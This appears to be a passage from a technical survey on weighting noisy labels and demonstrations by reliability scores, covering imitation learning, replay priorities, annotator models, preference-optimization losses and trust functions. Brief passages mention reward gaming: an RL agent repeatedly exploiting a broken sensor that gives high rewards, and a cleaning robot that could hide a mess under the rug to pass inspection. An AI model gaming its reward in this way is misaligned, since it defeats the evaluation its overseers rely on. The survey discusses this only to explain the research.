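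In a weighted loss, the mistake gives the unassessed items about a third of the weight they should have relative to the assessed ones. The effect is much worse in a noise-corrected likelihood for yes/no labels. If the true answer is always "yes" and 80.5% of the records are labeled "yes", a default of 0.3 implies that most records are wrong, and the network learns to predict "no" with complete confidence.

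Selection can also make the data look too good. If auditors check 1,000 items from well-known sources and find 98% sound, the rest are 79.8% sound. In both cases, removing 1% of the dataset hardly changes the quality of the remainder, so the default should be close to the rate for the whole dataset. The developer has to estimate that rate from a random sample. With 200 items, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5.

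Auditors can still spend most of their time on suspicious items if they record how they chose which items to check. Suppose a rule flags 5,000 of 100,000 items, and the auditors check 900 flagged items and 100 unflagged ones. They find that 30% of the flagged items they checked are sound, as are 83% of the unflagged ones. The estimate for the whole dataset is then (5,000 × 0.30 + 95,000 × 0.83)/100,000, or about 80%. Giving each group its own default, 0.30 for flagged items and 0.83 for the rest, is better than using 0.80 for every item. Both methods require the auditors to choose items at random within each group.

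In reinforcement learning, a default reliability score based on an early audit can become too high for the transitions the agent collects most often, because the agent keeps returning to any broken sensor that gives it high rewards.

### Predicting the missing scores

A developer can train a model to predict the missing scores instead of giving every unassessed example the same one. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) did this for agents that learn by copying recorded behaviour, some of it expert and some not. Their score r is the probability that a state-action pair came from the best policy, so it measures how good the demonstration is, not how accurately it was recorded. They argue that such scores can be easier to collect than perfect demonstrations. For example, a basketball fan can judge a play without being able to perform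 it.

Both methods extend generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. If the demonstrations are a mixture of good and bad, the agent learns to imitate the mixture.

The first method, 2IWIL, predicts the missing scores with a classifier and then weights the demonstrations. The classifier outputs a number g for each pair, which a sigmoid function converts into a score. The obvious loss for a scored pair is a soft-target loss, r·ℓ(g) + (1 − r)·ℓ(−g), where ℓ(g) is small when g is high. Wu and colleagues rearrange it as

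r · [ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g)

The last term doesn't contain the score, so the algorithm can average it over unscored pairs as well. With the logistic loss, the bracket equals −g. The scored pairs push g up in proportion to their scores, while all pairs, scored or not, push it down. Including the unscored pairs makes the estimate less noisy without assigning them a default score.

The algorithm then estimates the share α of optimal pairs as the mean of the known scores, predicts a score for every unscored pair, and trains the agent with GAIL, weighting each pair by its score divided by α. If a third of the pairs are optimal, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3. Dividing by α makes the average weight 1, so multiplying every score by the same factor would not change the weights.

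Rearranging the loss can make its estimate from a finite sample negative, and the classifier then overfits. Wu and colleagues prevent this by keeping the part of the loss that can turn negative from falling below zero. The unbiased corrected loss for noisy labels has a similar weakness.

The second method, IC-GAIL, never assigns scores to the unscored pairs. The demonstrations are a mixture of optimal behaviour, with share α, and poor behaviour, with share 1 − α. IC-GAIL builds a second mixture in the same proportions, using the agent's behaviour for the optimal part and the scored pairs, each weighted by 1 − r, for the poor part. It then trains the agent until the discriminator can't distinguish the two mixtures. Since the poor part is the same in both, they match only when the agent behaves optimally.

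If α is small, the agent contributes so little to its mixture that it gets almost no signal. Wu and colleagues therefore set the agent's share to at least 0.7 in all their experiments, although the true α was about 0.33. This biases the objective, but it worked in practice.

They tested both methods on five simulated robots. An optimal policy and two partly trained ones supplied equal numbers of pairs, and a random 20% of the pairs had scores. The datasets ranged from 2,500 pairs for HalfCheetah to 20 for Hopper, of which four had scores. The baselines handle unassessed data more simply. Plain GAIL uses all the pairs and gives every pair full weight, while weighted GAIL uses only the scored pairs.

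The two new methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, both beat the baselines by a large margin. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but reached better final results, close to the optimal policy on four of the five robots. The exception was Walker2d, where the new methods helped less. Excluding the unscored pairs gave only about 20% of optimal performance on Walker2d, compared with at least 40% on the other robots, on a scale where random behaviour is zero. Adding more unscored pairs improved both new methods.

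The scores in these experiments were probably better than people would provide. They came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the demonstration data. In a test on Ant, a four-legged robot, both methods tolerated random noise in the scores, but the test didn't include scores that were consistently too high or too low.

The method also assumes that the scored pairs are a random sample, and selective assessment can make its predictions badly wrong. Suppose a third of the unscored pairs look suspicious and have a true score of 0.3, while the others have a true score of 0.9. Auditors score 20% of the data but prefer suspicious pairs, which make up two thirds of their sample. Minimising the 2IWIL loss then gives a predicted score of 0.5 for both groups, because the overrepresented suspicious pairs have their predicted score raised too much and the good pairs too little. Training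 the classifier on the scored pairs alone would recover 0.3 and 0.9, but the estimate would be noisier. Trust functions likewise depend on the examples they learned from.

### Doing without scores for the task at hand

Later methods need fewer scores, or none. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) reviews several. CAIL needs only a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. WGAIL calculates scores from the discriminator and the agent's policy. BCND, which learns from recorded data alone, uses the probability that the current policy gives to the demonstrated action as the score.

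Scores that come from the learner can reinforce its mistakes. If most demonstrations are poor, BCND's policy first learns the poor behaviour and then gives it high scores. Wang and colleagues warn that when much of the data is bad, such methods may do no better than ignoring the problem.

The imitation-learning method UID assumes that some fraction of the demonstrations resembles what the agent currently does, and trains the discriminator to favour the rest without estimating scores. Early in training the agent performs badly, so it mostly resembles the bad demonstrations and learns to imitate the good ones. As it improves, it resembles different demonstrations, so the ones it learns to imitate change too. The developer still has to choose the fraction, which replaces the default score as the assumption about unassessed data.

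Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, use scores from a related task. For example, demonstrations might come with scores for a simulated robot arm but not for the real one. Their algorithm learns to predict scores in the simulation, then trains a second network to translate the real arm's states and actions into the same internal representation as the simulated arm's, so that the score predictor works on both.

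Matching single steps could pair the wrong ones. In the researchers' example of a burger-making robot, placing the bottom bun might be matched with placing the lettuce. They therefore match sequences of several lengths, which helps tell these steps apart because the bottom bun always comes before the fillings. This approach produced better policies than the alternatives in three simulated environments and in a reaching task on a real robot. It works only if the two environments really correspond, and any mistake that scorers make in the simulation will carry over to the robot.

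### New transitions and missing rewards

Prioritized replay gives each new transition a default priority, the highest that any transition has had so far. *Prioritized Experience Replay* explains that this guarantees the learner sees each one at least once. In the paper's experiments, the proportional variant worked best with an exponent of 0.6 on the priorities. With that exponent, if the highest priority is 1 and a typical priority is 0.05, a new transition is about six times as likely to be drawn as a typical one.

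A high default is safe here because the learner replaces it with the actual TD error as soon as it draws the transition. A low default could last much longer, since the learner updates a priority only when it draws the transition. The paper notes that a transition with a low error on its first visit may effectively never be drawn again, because the memory deletes its oldest contents to make room.

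The same reasoning doesn't support a high default for reliability. Replaying a transition shows the learner's prediction error, but not whether the reward was correct. If a false reward is stored with c = 1, it keeps that score until someone checks it, however often the learner replays it. A developer can store the two numbers separately, setting the initial priority high and basing the default reliability on a random audit.

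In other cases the reward is missing altogether. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but has to do well on all of them. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail. Nobody has time to do that inspection for every training episode.

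The simplest approach is to discard the episodes without a reward, but according to the paper this would probably make learning very slow. The paper suggests training a model to predict the missing rewards and giving the predictions less weight than observed rewards. The lower weight matters because the predictions aren't independent evidence. If a model learns from 10 observed rewards and predicts 90 others, weighting them all equally would give the predictions, including their errors, nine times the total weight of the observations.

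The paper also proposes using the transitions without a reward to improve value estimates or learn a model of the environment. A single default score near zero for the whole transition would prevent both uses, so the reward and the next state need separate scores.

The agent may also learn easier substitutes for the real evaluation, such as asking the user whether the room is clean or checking for visible dirt, but it has to learn when they are valid. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the room look clean but fails a detailed inspection, so an agent that learns from occasional inspections has a reason not to do it.

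The paper distinguishes rewards that are visible at random from active learning, where the agent requests the rewards that would be most useful. Active learning uses the overseer's time better, but it assesses examples selectively, so the average of the requested rewards is a poor default for the unassessed examples. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the reward is available only in a narrow range of settings and the agent has to succeed in a wider range.

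### Scores that change after the model has learned

An assessor might not score an example until the model has already trained on it with the default score. The new score doesn't reverse those updates, so how much it helps depends on the model and on how much training remains.

For a simple average, the correction is exact. If nine records have the value 1 and one has the value 10, the average is 1.9. Setting the last record's weight to zero subtracts 10 from the sum and 1 from the count, which gives (19 − 10)/(10 − 1) = 1. Linear regression with enough varied data has a single best solution, so continued training with the revised scores reaches the same result as training with them from the start. With a neural network, continued training may not reach the same result, because every update after the mistake started from parameters that the mistake had already changed.

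A developer could try to compensate in the remaining passes over the data. Suppose the plan is K passes, the network has already made k of them with weight c, and the revised score is c′. To give the example the intended total weight, each remaining pass should use

(K·c′ − k·c) / (K − k)

With ten planned passes, an old weight of 1 and a new score of 0.2, the weight for the remaining passes is 0.11 if the revision comes after one pass and −0.33 if it comes after four. A negative weight trains the network to make the recorded label less likely, and because the ordinary loss has no upper limit, this can do a lot of damage. The formula also assumes that the example's gradient stays the same during training, which is rarely true. If the network passes over the data only once, there is no later pass in which to compensate. The developer then has to retrain from a copy saved before the network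 saw the example, or apply the score only to the next model.

Stored priorities can also go out of date when nobody has revised anything. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* found that ordinary prioritized replay consistently made language-model agents worse, because old attempts kept high priorities after the model had changed. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is the number of training steps since the attempt was collected. With τ = 100, an attempt with a priority of 5 falls below a fresh one with a priority of 1 after 161 steps.

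The paper tested this decay on eight tasks with models of up to 7 billion parameters. It improved results by 46% on a search task and by 367% on the puzzle game Sokoban, compared with training that discards each attempt after one use. The decay reduces the influence of old errors and old correct records equally. It measures how relevant an attempt is to the current model, so it can't replace a reliability score. When the priority comes from the size of the reward, the method fixes its base value at collection, so a developer who later corrects the reward also has to update the priority.

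Lowering a score may have no effect when the example is the only evidence. In the earlier example, a single doubtful transition taught the agent that state B had a value of 10. If an overseer discovers that the reward was false and sets c to zero, no data remains to change B's estimate, and the agent continues to choose B. If the overseer instead corrects the reward to zero and restores c to 1, further training lowers B's estimate towards zero, and the value of state A falls too.

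## Where scores come from and how accurate they are

A scorer has to use indirect evidence, such as other annotators' labels, the labels of similar examples, or the probability a trained model gives the recorded label. Most of this evidence can't distinguish a correct label from a mistake that the other annotators or the model also make. Developers can also learn weights directly from a small set of clean held-out data, but those weights measure how useful an example is for training rather than how reliable it is.

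### Agreement between annotators

The simplest score is the share of annotators who chose the recorded label, but this counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' accuracy and the true labels together. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step uses the annotators' estimated accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and the second uses those probabilities to update the accuracies.

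Suppose A, B and C each answer the same 100 yes/no questions. They all agree on 60, A and B outvote C on 30, and the others outvote A on 5 and B on 5. If the calculation starts from vote shares, a unanimous answer has a probability of 1 of being right, a two-to-one majority answer has 0.67, and the minority answer has 0.33. A's expected number of right answers is then 60 + 35 × 0.67 + 5 × 0.33 = 85, so A's estimated accuracy is 0.85. B's is also 0.85, and C's is 0.77.

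Bayes' rule then combines the votes. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the odds that A and B are right when they outvote C are (0.85/0.15) × (0.85/0.15) × (0.233/0.767) = 9.8, a probability of 0.91. When B and C outvote A, the votes of A and B cancel because their accuracies are equal, so the probability that the majority answer is right equals C's accuracy, 0.77. After further rounds, the accuracies settle at 0.95 for A and B and 0.67 for C. The majority answer is then 99% likely to be right when C dissents, but only 67% likely when A or B does. Vote shares would give 0.67 in both cases.

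This simplified version estimates one accuracy per annotator. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, which helps with an annotator who says "yes" too often. Both versions assume that annotators err independently. If A and B both favour longer answers, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and disagreeing with them lowers C's, even when C is right.

### Estimating annotators' reliability during training

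Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to compare. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model in training as the second opinion. Let p be the model's current probability that the recorded preference is right, and η the estimated reliability of the annotator who gave it. The score for the label is

w = p·η / [p·η + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

For an annotator with η = 0.9, the score is 0.9 when the model is undecided, 0.5 when p is 0.1, and 0.08 when p is 0.01. The annotator's new reliability is the average score of their labels. The software updates this average a little with every batch.

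The model then trains with w as a soft target. This gives the same gradient as the noise-corrected likelihood with η in place of c, so the new part of RE-PO is learning a value of c for each annotator. When η is above 0.5, w is always above p, so even a label with a score near zero pushes the model towards the recorded preference, though very weakly. This contradicts Cao and colleagues, who write that such a score turns training towards the opposite preference.

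Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the annotators' true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But a biased model can lower a good annotator's estimated reliability. Suppose the model is biased toward long answers and gives a probability of 0.1 to every choice by a careful annotator who prefers short, accurate ones. If the model's probabilities stayed at 0.1, the annotator's estimated reliability would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and 0.01. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause this failure, but they didn't see it with the instruction-tuned models they used.

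A test of the estimates added random errors to copies of a dataset, with GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliabilities followed the true ones closely. However, random errors are the easiest case because they don't match any bias in the model.

They also tested whether the scores improve training, mainly by comparing RE-PO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised the win rate, corrected for answer length, from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

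RE-PO's largest gain over DPO was with Mistral-7B, where the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. The data for this comparison had no annotator identities, so the researchers treated all labels as one person's work. When they set the starting reliability to 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, the win rate was about 31%. Ordinary label smoothing, which needs no scores, beat RE-PO in a few of the other comparisons.

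### Agreement with similar examples

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looked for errors in 11 datasets that label comments and conversations as harmful or harmless. The method needs only one label per text. An embedding model converts each text to a list of numbers, and the software finds its neighbours, the texts with the most similar numbers. The text's score is the cosine similarity between the shares of its neighbours that have each label and its own recorded label.

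If 8 of a text's 10 neighbours are labelled "safe" and 2 are labelled "unsafe", a "safe" label on that text scores 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97 and an "unsafe" label scores 0.24. These scores aren't probabilities, since they add up to more than 1, and an even split gives both labels 0.71. To decide how many labels to flag, the method estimates each label's error rate from how often the labels of neighbouring texts match in pairs and triples. If it estimates that 10% of 5,000 "safe" labels are wrong, it flags the 500 with the lowest scores.

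The method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels, from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. People did not fully check whether the flagged labels were wrong. The harmlessness figure is high partly because the researchers split each comparison into two conversations and labelled the preferred one harmless, even if both were harmful.

The method assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label. This is risky for safety data, since a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request can share most of their words. The estimated error rates also look unreliable. For toxicity, the estimate is that annotators marked 30% of harmless comments as toxic. At least 30% of all comments would then be labelled toxic, but in the data harmless labels outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one. A rebalanced sample might explain the difference.

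Zhu and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2, which are small and old by current standards, on the corrected labels. On test examples where the original and corrected labels agreed, BERT's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.3% on one conversation dataset and from 48.0% to 63.2% on the harmlessness data. That test leaves out the examples whose labels were changed, so it can't show whether the corrections were right.

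### The trained model's own likelihood

If a trained model assigns a preference a very low probability, the preference may be a labelling error. But a model that has also learned from the wrong labels may assign them a high probability. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces a loss called Hölder-DPO, designed to prevent this.

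They wanted a "redescending" loss, a term from robust statistics. The term is defined using the influence function, which measures how much the learned parameters change when a tiny fraction of the labels is wrong. A loss is redescending if a wrong label's influence falls to zero as the label becomes more extreme, which here means as the model's probability p for that label approaches zero. If the influence were only limited, every extreme error could still change the parameters by the maximum amount.

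The proof that earlier losses lack this property first shows that the influence of wrong labels is proportional to the average gradient they produce. It is then enough to examine the gradient as p approaches zero. DPO scales the gradient by 1 − p, which approaches 1. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowers this limit to 0.9, and R-DPO, which applies the unbiased corrected loss to preferences, raises it to 1.125. Dr. DPO also has a limit above zero, and the influence under IPO, which uses a squared error, is unbounded.

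Hölder-DPO multiplies a wrong label's influence by p^γ, where γ is usually 2. At p = 0.01, this reduces the influence to a ten-thousandth of what it is under DPO. The proof covers five earlier losses, but not the noise-corrected likelihood, under which a wrong label's influence also falls to zero. The same is true of RE-PO when the annotator's reliability is below 1. Under all three losses, a correct label also has almost no effect if it contradicts a confident model.

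After training, p serves as the score for each preference. Hölder-DPO also estimates what share of the labels is right, using a formula that for γ = 2 simplifies to

share right = mean(p) · mean(p²) / mean(p³)

The method assumes that a well-trained model gives wrong labels a probability close to zero. If 80 correct pairs have p = 0.9 and 20 wrong pairs have p = 0, the formula gives exactly 0.80. If the wrong pairs have p = 0.3, it gives 0.88, so the estimated error rate is 12% instead of 20%. It would also give 0.88 if all 100 labels were correct but 20 of them had p = 0.3 because they were hard for the model.

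Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate by flipping preferences about film reviews. It was accurate up to an error rate of 20% but too low beyond that. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% and 93% of the flagged labels were wrong, so the method found about 55% of the errors. Setting γ to 6 raised the estimate to 41%, and the method found about 86% of the errors, but only 83% of the flagged labels were wrong. A developer who doesn't know the true error rate has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

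On Anthropic-HH, the estimate was about 25%, close to the 25.8% of pairs that had low or no support in the committee vote by Yeh and colleagues. But in many of the flagged pairs, the request was harmful and both responses supplied information, so neither ranking was clearly right. Removing the flagged pairs improved results with every loss tested, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

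### A learned scorer

*Trust Functions* describes a small neural network that learns to recognise when a weak model's labels are correct. The weak model, called the teacher, answers questions from a dataset with known answers. For each answer, the developer saves the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token, which is the set of internal numbers from which the teacher computes its output. The small network takes this hidden state as input and learns to predict whether the answer was right, giving a score between 0 and 1. It can then score the teacher's answers to questions without known answers, and a stronger model, called the student, trains on the highest-scoring answers.

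The accuracy of the scores depends heavily on where the hidden state is taken from. In a chess test, the final token of the answer gave an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the final token of the question and 0.77 for an average over the answer. AUC is the chance that a random correct label scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.84 after training on 1,000 labelled puzzles and needed 50,000 to reach 0.96.

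The main results below also include calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the share of labels that are correct, and purity, the share of correct labels among those the filter keeps.

| Task | Teacher | AUC | Calibration error | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 98% |
| Maths (OMNI-MATH) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Maths (MATH) | Gemma 3-1B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 95% |
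| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 95% |

The general-knowledge figures are averages over five multiple-choice tests, for a network trained on a sixth, MMLU. The AUC was at least 0.997 on the two ARC tests and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Overlap may explain the near-perfect results, since MMLU's auxiliary training set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. The results on SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore a safer guide to how the network performs on new questions.

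#### What the students gained

The paper measures recovery, the student's improvement from filtered weak labels as a percentage of its improvement from the same number of true labels. Recovery was 93% to 114% on general knowledge and 89% to 93% on maths. On chess, it was 98% to 110% for Qwen students but as low as 76% for OLMo students. For general knowledge and maths, the researchers used true answers to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. A developer without those answers would have to set the number another way.

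Weak labels can be useful even without a good scorer. On general knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 77.3% before training, 83.8% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 84.9% with the trust function and 85.2% with true labels. Choosing labels by the teacher's confidence gave 84.8% when the teacher's prompt included five worked examples, and choosing them with public reward models gave 82.6%.

The trust function made a bigger difference when Gemma 3-1B taught Llama 3.1-8B mathematics. The student scored 45.8% before training. Training on randomly selected examples lowered this to 43.0%, and selecting them by the teacher's confidence lowered it to 41.3%. Selecting them with the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels. A specialised mathematics reward model with 72 billion parameters performed about as well as the trust function in two comparisons with Qwen students.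 The students scored 23.3% with the reward model and 22.0% with the trust function in one comparison, and 27.5% and 27.9% in the other.

On chess, Qwen3-14B did better with filtered labels (44.1%) than with true ones (39.9%). Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept, because replacing their labels with the official solutions lowered the result only to 43.6%. The kept puzzles were easier than average, but random puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%. The filter evidently selects for usefulness as well as correctness, so recovery depends on more than how accurate the scores are.

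On the chess data, the researchers also built a chain in which each trained student became the teacher of a larger one. The chain started from a teacher with 6.9% accuracy and brought Qwen3-14B to 48.2%. Training Qwen3-14B directly on labels from the smallest teacher gave 44.1%, and a chain without filtering gave 39.1%. The researchers had enough puzzles with known solutions to train new trust functions along the way, which would be harder where true labels are scarce.

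A trust function can fail when the task format changes. One trained on chess and then used to score multiple-choice answers had an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing, although its calibration error was only 0.034. Both results are possible because a scorer that gives every label 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when the teacher is right half the time, even though its scores don't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

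#### Choosing a threshold

All these experiments used the scores for filtering. *Trust Functions* mentions that they could also weight the loss but doesn't test it. For a developer who doesn't know how many labels to keep, the paper offers a rule based on a small sample of labelled examples from the target task. At each possible threshold, the developer finds the share r of wrong labels among the n sampled labels above it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then gives an upper limit on the error rate:

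r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

δ is the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds the limit. The developer chooses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is below the target.

In a chess test with 3,000 sampled puzzles, a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.1, the rule set the threshold at 0.895 and kept 16.1% of the labels. About 474 sampled puzzles scored above the threshold. For a sample of that size, the formula added 4.9 percentage points to the observed error rate, which therefore had to be about 5% or less to meet the target. On held-out puzzles, the error rate stayed below 10%.

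The limit holds with 90% confidence for one threshold chosen in advance, but 3,000 were tried, and one could pass by luck. The standard correction divides δ by 3,000. For a threshold that keeps 474 puzzles, this raises the added margin to 10.4 points, so the threshold fails even if every label is right. The lowest corrected limit in the test was 15.1%. A developer can keep a formal guarantee by trying far fewer thresholds, or by choosing the threshold on one half of the sample and checking it on the other.

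### Comparing datasets without any true labels

*Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for ranking whole datasets when no true labels are available. The method needs a second observation of each item. For example, if a hospital reports diagnoses, the second observation could be a cheap blood test for each patient. The test can be inaccurate and its error rates unknown.

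The software counts how often each test result occurs with each reported diagnosis. Correct diagnoses separate the patients into groups with different patterns of results. Wrong diagnoses mix the groups and make the patterns more alike. The Gram determinant score measures how different they are, as the squared volume of the shape that the patterns span. Let P hold the probability of each test result for each true diagnosis, and let Q hold the share of patients with each combination of true and reported diagnosis. The score is

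det[(PQ)ᵀ(PQ)] = det(PᵀP) · det(Q)²

The first factor depends only on the test, and the second only on the reports. If two hospitals report on the same patients, the first factor is the same for both, so the choice of test doesn't affect their ranking.

Suppose half the patients are ill and a hospital misreports a share e of both the ill and the healthy. The score, det(Q)², is then (1 − 2e)²/16. An error rate of 10% gives 64% of the score for perfect reports, 20% gives 36%, and 50% gives zero. An error rate of 90% also gives 64%, because swapping every label changes only the sign of det(Q), which squaring removes.

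A correct ranking therefore depends on several conditions:

- The datasets describe the same items.
- Each true label appears correctly more often than as any particular wrong label. (To rank a perfect dataset above a flawed one, it is enough that the flawed one isn't just a consistent renaming of the labels.)
- The second observation depends on the true label and, once that is fixed, not on the reported one.
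- No true label produces a pattern of observations that is a mixture of the other labels' patterns. If two illnesses gave identical test results, no score could detect confusion between them.

Under these conditions, a perfect dataset scores highest, and adding random errors to a dataset lowers its score. The guarantee that a dataset with fewer errors scores higher is much narrower. With two equally common labels, it applies only when at most 1 label in 256 is wrong and one dataset has less than a quarter as many errors as the other. Chen and colleagues prove that no score can always rank datasets by their number of errors, even when most labels are right. Estimating the score from finite data adds uncertainty.

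In simulations with 4,000 labels and six patterns of error, the score fell steadily as errors increased. Chen and colleagues also applied it to US employment figures, with tax deposits as the second observation. The first release scored 3.5 million, the one-month revision 24.9 million and the final figures 33.9 million. They caution that statisticians may have used tax records in the revisions, which would violate the third condition. The score could help a developer choose between contractors who label the same items, but it doesn't measure how reliable any single label is.

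### Costs and calibration checks

Human labels are usually the largest expense. Zhu and colleagues report that Jigsaw, which published one of the datasets they used, paid 1.5 cents per judgement. At that price, judging two million comments ten times in each of seven categories would cost about $2.1 million.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Several labels per item | Annotators |
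| RE-PO | One label per pair, preferably with annotator identities | Little beyond ordinary training |
| Nearest neighbours | An embedding of each text | One pass of a small model and a search |
| Hölder-DPO | Preferences with fewer than half the labels wrong | A training run and one scoring pass |
| Trust function | True labels for a task in the same format | True labels; the teacher's computation is needed anyway |
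| Gram determinant | A second observation of each item | Collecting the observations |

Before using a score as a probability, a developer should have experts check the labels in a random sample of the target data, then group the examples by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its labels that are correct. Suppose a group of 200 examples has an average score of 0.8, and 150 of its labels (75%) are correct. The 95% margin of error is 6 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could be chance. With 1,000 examples the margin is 2.7 points, and the same gap would probably not be chance. The developer should repeat the check for each source and label, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another can look calibrated overall.

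If the scores rank examples well but have the wrong values, the developer can fit a curve that converts each score to the observed share of correct labels. The nearest-neighbour score needs this step because even a label with no clear support among its neighbours gets 0.71. A curve can't fix scores that rank no better than chance, a problem that the Brier score, or mean squared error, helps detect. The trust function had a Brier score of 0.07 on new multiple-choice tests after learning from MMLU, but 0.235 after learning from chess, close to the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

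A calibrated score can still be the wrong input for a particular loss. RE-PO's w already depends on the probability the model gives the recorded preference, so using w as the score in the noise-corrected likelihood would count that probability twice. If η is 0.9 and that probability is 0.1, then w is 0.5. The loss pushes the model towards the label with strength 0.4 when the score is η, and with strength 0 when the score is w.

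## Whether weighting changes what large networks learn

Even accurate reliability scores are of little use as loss weights if the network would have learned the same thing without them. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with very different loss weights and found that the weights had an effect early in training, which faded once a network had fitted all its training data. They studied importance weights, which correct for a mismatch between the training data and the data a model will later be used on. Both importance weights and reliability scores multiply each example's loss by a fixed factor.

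### Why weights fade

A training set is separable for a given model if some choice of parameters makes the model predict every example's recorded label. Large networks can usually fit all the labels this way, even when some are wrong. Fitting one example then doesn't require misclassifying another, so there is no trade-off between examples for the example weights to affect.

Let z be the logit of the recorded label. When z is large, the usual loss is close to e^(−z), so a weight of c gives

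c · e^(−z) = e^(−(z + log(1/c)))

A weight of 0.05 has the same effect as adding 3 to the logit, and a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting 5.5. On separable data, the logits keep growing because a higher logit always lowers the loss a little further. The shifts stay constant, so they eventually become negligible by comparison.

Suppose the data consist of a "yes" at x = 1 with a weight of 256 and a "no" at x = −1 with a weight of 1, and the model's logit for "yes" is θx + b. Training in small steps from zero brings b to about ½ log 256 = 2.8, while θ keeps growing. The boundary between the two answers lies at −b/θ, which is −0.28 when θ is 10 and −0.03 when θ is 100. It slowly approaches zero, where unweighted training puts it from the start. Since θ grows with the logarithm of training time, reaching 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

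If a network can fit a mislabelled record without disturbing the others, a low weight only delays learning the wrong label. With a weight of 0.05, the network needs about 20 times as many steps to give the wrong label the same probability. Filtering avoids this problem because it sets the weight to exactly zero, so the record contributes no gradient.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for linear models. On separable data, training leads to the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. After t steps, the remaining distance from that solution is at most proportional to

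(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the widest possible margin, and every weight lies between 1/M and M before rescaling. D is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and an ideal set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Training is fastest when the hard examples have the largest weights. Reliability scores may instead give hard examples smaller weights, because many scorers give low scores to records to which a model assigns low probability.

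For neural networks, Xu and colleagues showed that the best solution under a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters reaches the same margin however the training examples are weighted. This result is weaker because two networks with equal margins can still make different predictions on new inputs. It also assumes a network without bias terms, and the experiments used only five hidden units.

Learning the weights together with the classifier may not help either. In a small experiment by Xu and colleagues, a second model set the weights. It gave hard examples more weight at first, then weighted all examples nearly equally.

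### Cats, dogs and penalties

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1 and made 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class much more often. By the end, the share of test images it classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

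Networks trained with different weightings also agreed about individual images. After a majority vote over nine runs of each weighting, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same answer for a typical test image. Single runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The vote removes some randomness, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the weights evidently affected the networks' answers no more than the random seed did.

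The fading persisted when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels. Reliability scores are meant for situations like this, but the researchers still weighted whole classes and did not give the flipped labels lower weights than the correct ones. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether a reliability score can keep a network from learning errors.

Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting. Networks trained on fewer cat images classified more images as dogs, and giving the remaining cat images a larger weight did not correct this.

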